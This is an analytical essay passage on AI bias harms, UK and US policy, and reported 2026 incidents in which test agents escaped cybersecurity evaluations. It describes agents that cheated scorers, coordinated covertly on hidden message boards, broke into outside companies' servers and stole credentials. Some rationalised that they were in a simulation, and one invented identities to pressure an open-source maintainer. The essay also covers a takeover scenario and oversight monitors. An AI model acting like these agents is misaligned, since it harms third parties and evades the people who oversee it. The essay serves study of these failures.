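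How much the institute gave up is less clear. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its founding plan listed societal impacts among its priorities, which does not support Hogarth's claim, but its practice fits his account better. For example, its joint test with the American institute in November 2024 did not cover discrimination. If bias was never a large part of the work, dropping it changed little, but critics can fairly reply that the institute had already put security ahead of it by then.

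Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that his department would deal with bias in other ways, naming its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports projects to reduce discrimination. The challenge had opened in 2023 with about £400,000, compared with £100 million for the institute. Regulators also enforce equality and data protection law, so these were not Britain's only efforts against biased systems, but they were a very small substitute for a place in the government's main testing body.

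The change separated crime and national security from fairness, which does not fit a simple contrast between present and future harms. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and one of the team's first subjects was AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The government also planned to outlaw possession of AI tools designed to produce such images. Fraud stayed in the institute's remit.

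Politics probably had more to do with this than calculations about extinction. Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with recent calls to avoid being risk-averse about AI, and the government presented the new name as part of its plan for economic growth. Pairing bias with freedom of speech also suggests that ministers wanted to keep the institute out of arguments about what chatbots may say, which had become heated in Washington. Some people who work on extinction risk had wanted to separate their subject from bias for a similar reason. The security label may have protected research on severe risks from politicians who disliked the word "safety", but work on bias had no such protection.

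### Washington

Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed both catastrophic risks and present harms. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and told agencies to guard against discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits. Donald Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Neither set of rules survived at the expense of the other, as the new administration regarded both as obstacles to American companies.

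Federal politicians have since tried to limit state regulation of AI. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. In the order, he criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the language about disclosure could apply to safety laws like SB 53. He exempted child protection from the national framework that he asked officials to draft for Congress.

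In September 2026, Trump announced that leading technology executives had signed a voluntary accord to "self-police" AI development. The next day, Newsom signed the workplace laws and attacked Trump for failing to deliver comprehensive federal regulation, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot override the state laws SB 53 and SB 947, though an act of Congress could.

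Such an act might also create a direct conflict between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms, of which there is little evidence so far. If Congress required safety tests for the most powerful models and, in return for industry's support, cancelled state rules on automated firing and discrimination, workers would lose a protection as a direct result of a law against catastrophe. That loss would be clear without estimating what would have happened otherwise.

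## Observed harms and the agent incidents of 2026

Critics of the focus on catastrophe usually contrast real harms with speculative ones. Until recently the contrast was fairly sharp. Courts, regulators and researchers had documented harms to people from AI systems, while the loss of control that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about existed mainly in thought experiments and staged tests. But in the summer of 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to attack those targets.

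### Arrests, sexual images and job applications

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Facial-recognition software had matched a blurry picture of a shoplifter to his old driving-licence photograph. Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of such a match.

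The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after false facial recognition matches. The true number is probably higher, because suspects don't always learn that software identified them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the American standards agency NIST, tested 189 algorithms. In checks of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones.

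Sexual deepfakes affect far more people. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach et al., 2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims. The survey may have missed victims who don't know that an image of them exists. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down images of child sexual abuse, found 3,440 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. More searching could explain part of the increase, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

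The clearest official case in hiring involved a very simple program. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of setting its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant exposed the practice by sending the same application twice with different birth dates. The company denied wrongdoing but paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

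In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had three language models rank real CVs under different names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9%. The study didn't examine employers' decisions, so it doesn't show how many people missed out on jobs. But biased hiring software could affect many applicants. Workday, whose hiring software is the subject of an age-discrimination lawsuit, told the court that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In May 2025, the court let the claim proceed for a large group of applicants, but it had not decided whether the software discriminated.

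### What incident databases miss

Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. For example, the OECD (2025) classified an entry on proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as a hazard because AI had not yet harmed anyone.

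Recorded incidents of AI agents misbehaving have risen. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice June's total. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* cites a Centre for Long-Term Resilience figure of 11.3 incidents a day for the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. But the July count includes systems that lied or ignored an instruction as well as systems that attacked someone. Publicity about the worst cases that month may also have led people to report minor ones.

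Incident databases can include only the harms that somebody notices. If the iTutorGroup applicant had not applied again with a different birth date, more than 200 rejections would have gone unrecorded. Breaches by AI agents can go unnoticed too. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems, and neither of the two organisations that the company had reached when it published its findings had detected the breach. The databases therefore cannot show which kind of harm is more common.

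### Three sets of tests that reached outsiders

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had done it. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks on computers it thought were cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work separately began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service in May. Staff rebuilt the service after an outage in July, which wiped the messages, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

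METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents communicated illicitly and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's internal messaging.

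Each agent's task was to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours. They carried on because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the string. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

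Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face inferred that the agents were looking for the answers, while METR found that they more often joined to learn about the scorer. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One agent paused for this reason, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

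The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of these runs, the earliest in April. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

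The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems belonged to a real company but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In its reasoning, it had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then took the date, 2026, as proof that it was in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign of progress, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. The Hindustan Times reports that in this case an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

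The AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. This happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, and none of the other five models' 44. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were far from independent failures. That agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

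### Loss of control or poor security

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, regards the Hugging Face attack as a major warning. She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how large the change in behaviour seemed to her, not a probability. She fears that agents will set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and gradually gain control of the company's research. She thinks they will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

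The agents' conduct fits part of the theory of instrumental convergence. Their task was to retrieve a string of text, but they collected passwords and administrator rights, and OpenAI found that some began to seek access and information for the group's general use. Their conduct fits the theory's prediction about self-preservation less well. Several agents took part in experiments that ended their own runs early, which helped the group at the expense of their own tasks. An agent that simply maximised its own score would not do that. This cooperation is difficult for the theory to explain, but it isn't reassuring, because it made the attack more effective.

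Other writers connect the incident to the more modest idea of reward hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect" case of an AI pursuing success at a task in unintended ways. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described this failure ten years earlier.

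Sceptics blame the companies. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI used a failure of its own controls to advertise its models' power. She quotes the security specialist Dan Guido, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering could have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports the charge of negligence, since OpenAI's own report showed that it had missed several signs that agents were escaping their tests.

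The containment failures were not all alike, however:

| Who ran the tests | Internet access | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the agents found a way round | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Anthropic, in a later review |
| AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | The institute's security team |

Klonick's conclusion that "someone left the door open" describes Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's, in which agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. She was writing in July, a month before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. Open access doesn't fully explain the institute's case either. Some of its prompts wrongly implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

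Poor security explains why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they tried. OpenAI blamed alignment as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar tactics later.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), takes a middle position. It places the incidents at Level 2 on a scale of lost control that goes up to Level 5. It finds that all of them involved disabled safeguards, no live monitoring and some route to the internet. It also judges that the agents were trying to complete their tasks, or to appear to complete them, and had no broader goal.

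### Evidence since October

An experiment published in November supports the view that impossible tasks encourage this behaviour. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates the start of the Hugging Face incident with a group of agents, half of which had tasks they could not finish. Stuck agents asked for help on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. The experiment covers only this first step, which is far less serious than attacking another company.

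A less controlled case came from the research company Trajectory Labs, which told agents to obtain answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondary account, reports that in October about 40 of them probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The instruction never to give up makes the result less surprising, but nobody told the agents to attack a website.

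On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. That month, after computer failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, the homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed instead to a lack of network capacity, a software bug and a router installation.

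### What a breach implies about extinction

The incidents show that capable agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody requested, even after reasoning that those actions may be wrong. Before 2026, it was reasonable to doubt this. But the incidents can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the testers had disabled safeguards and chosen very hard tasks. The Breakthrough Journal compares such tests to test flights that push an aircraft to its limits, and says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. That is somewhat reassuring for ordinary customers, but less so if criminals obtain models without safeguards, and OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon.

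The incidents reveal even less about extinction. Suppose that someone gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. How far a breach should change this estimate depends on how much more likely such a breach would be if the claim were true. If it would be twice as likely, the estimate should rise to about 18%:

(0.1 × 2) ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.18

If the breach was equally likely whether or not people go on to control AI successfully, the estimate should stay at 10%. Nobody knows the real ratio of those two likelihoods. Persistent software with careless supervision might well have broken into Hugging Face even if people do go on to control AI, which suggests a modest update.

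*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a better way to describe such events, rating them by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. The Hugging Face breach was limited in severity, and people eventually stopped it, although the agents recovered from OpenAI's first clean-up within days. A UN scientific panel warned in September that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) endorses that conclusion. The panel is right, but its warning doesn't show that later attempts to stop such incidents will fail.

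### Harm from the tests themselves

In 2026 some tests meant to warn of catastrophe harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Hugging Face lost control of private data and credentials, and Mythos 5's package stole credentials from a security company that the model had not targeted. Work on catastrophic risk caused these present harms directly, rather than by diverting money or attention. People who defend dangerous-capability evaluation have to count them among its drawbacks.

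The incidents also divided the critics. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* faults many progressive critics for dismissing the reports as marketing. When someone asked Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she would not waste her time explaining that the Cookie Monster wasn't real. The article points out that outside investigators uncovered many of the breaches, which makes marketing an unlikely explanation. It adds that a criminal could direct a similar swarm at a water system, so the attack matters even to people who find the idea of rogue AI absurd.

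Klonick's proposed remedies don't depend on a belief in rogue AI either. She wants companies to report incidents, submit to independent audits and pay for harm to third parties. METR asks for more, including evidence about which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked its outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which shows why independence matters.

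Someone like Robert Williams needs much the same things: a record of what the software did, an outsider with the right to inspect it and an organisation that is liable for mistakes. Agent monitoring is less useful for finding present harms. The AI Security Institute is building monitors that flag an agent when it acts outside its task, but hiring software that ranks Black applicants lower is still doing the task its operator gave it. To find that harm, somebody has to compare results between groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with photographs in 2018.
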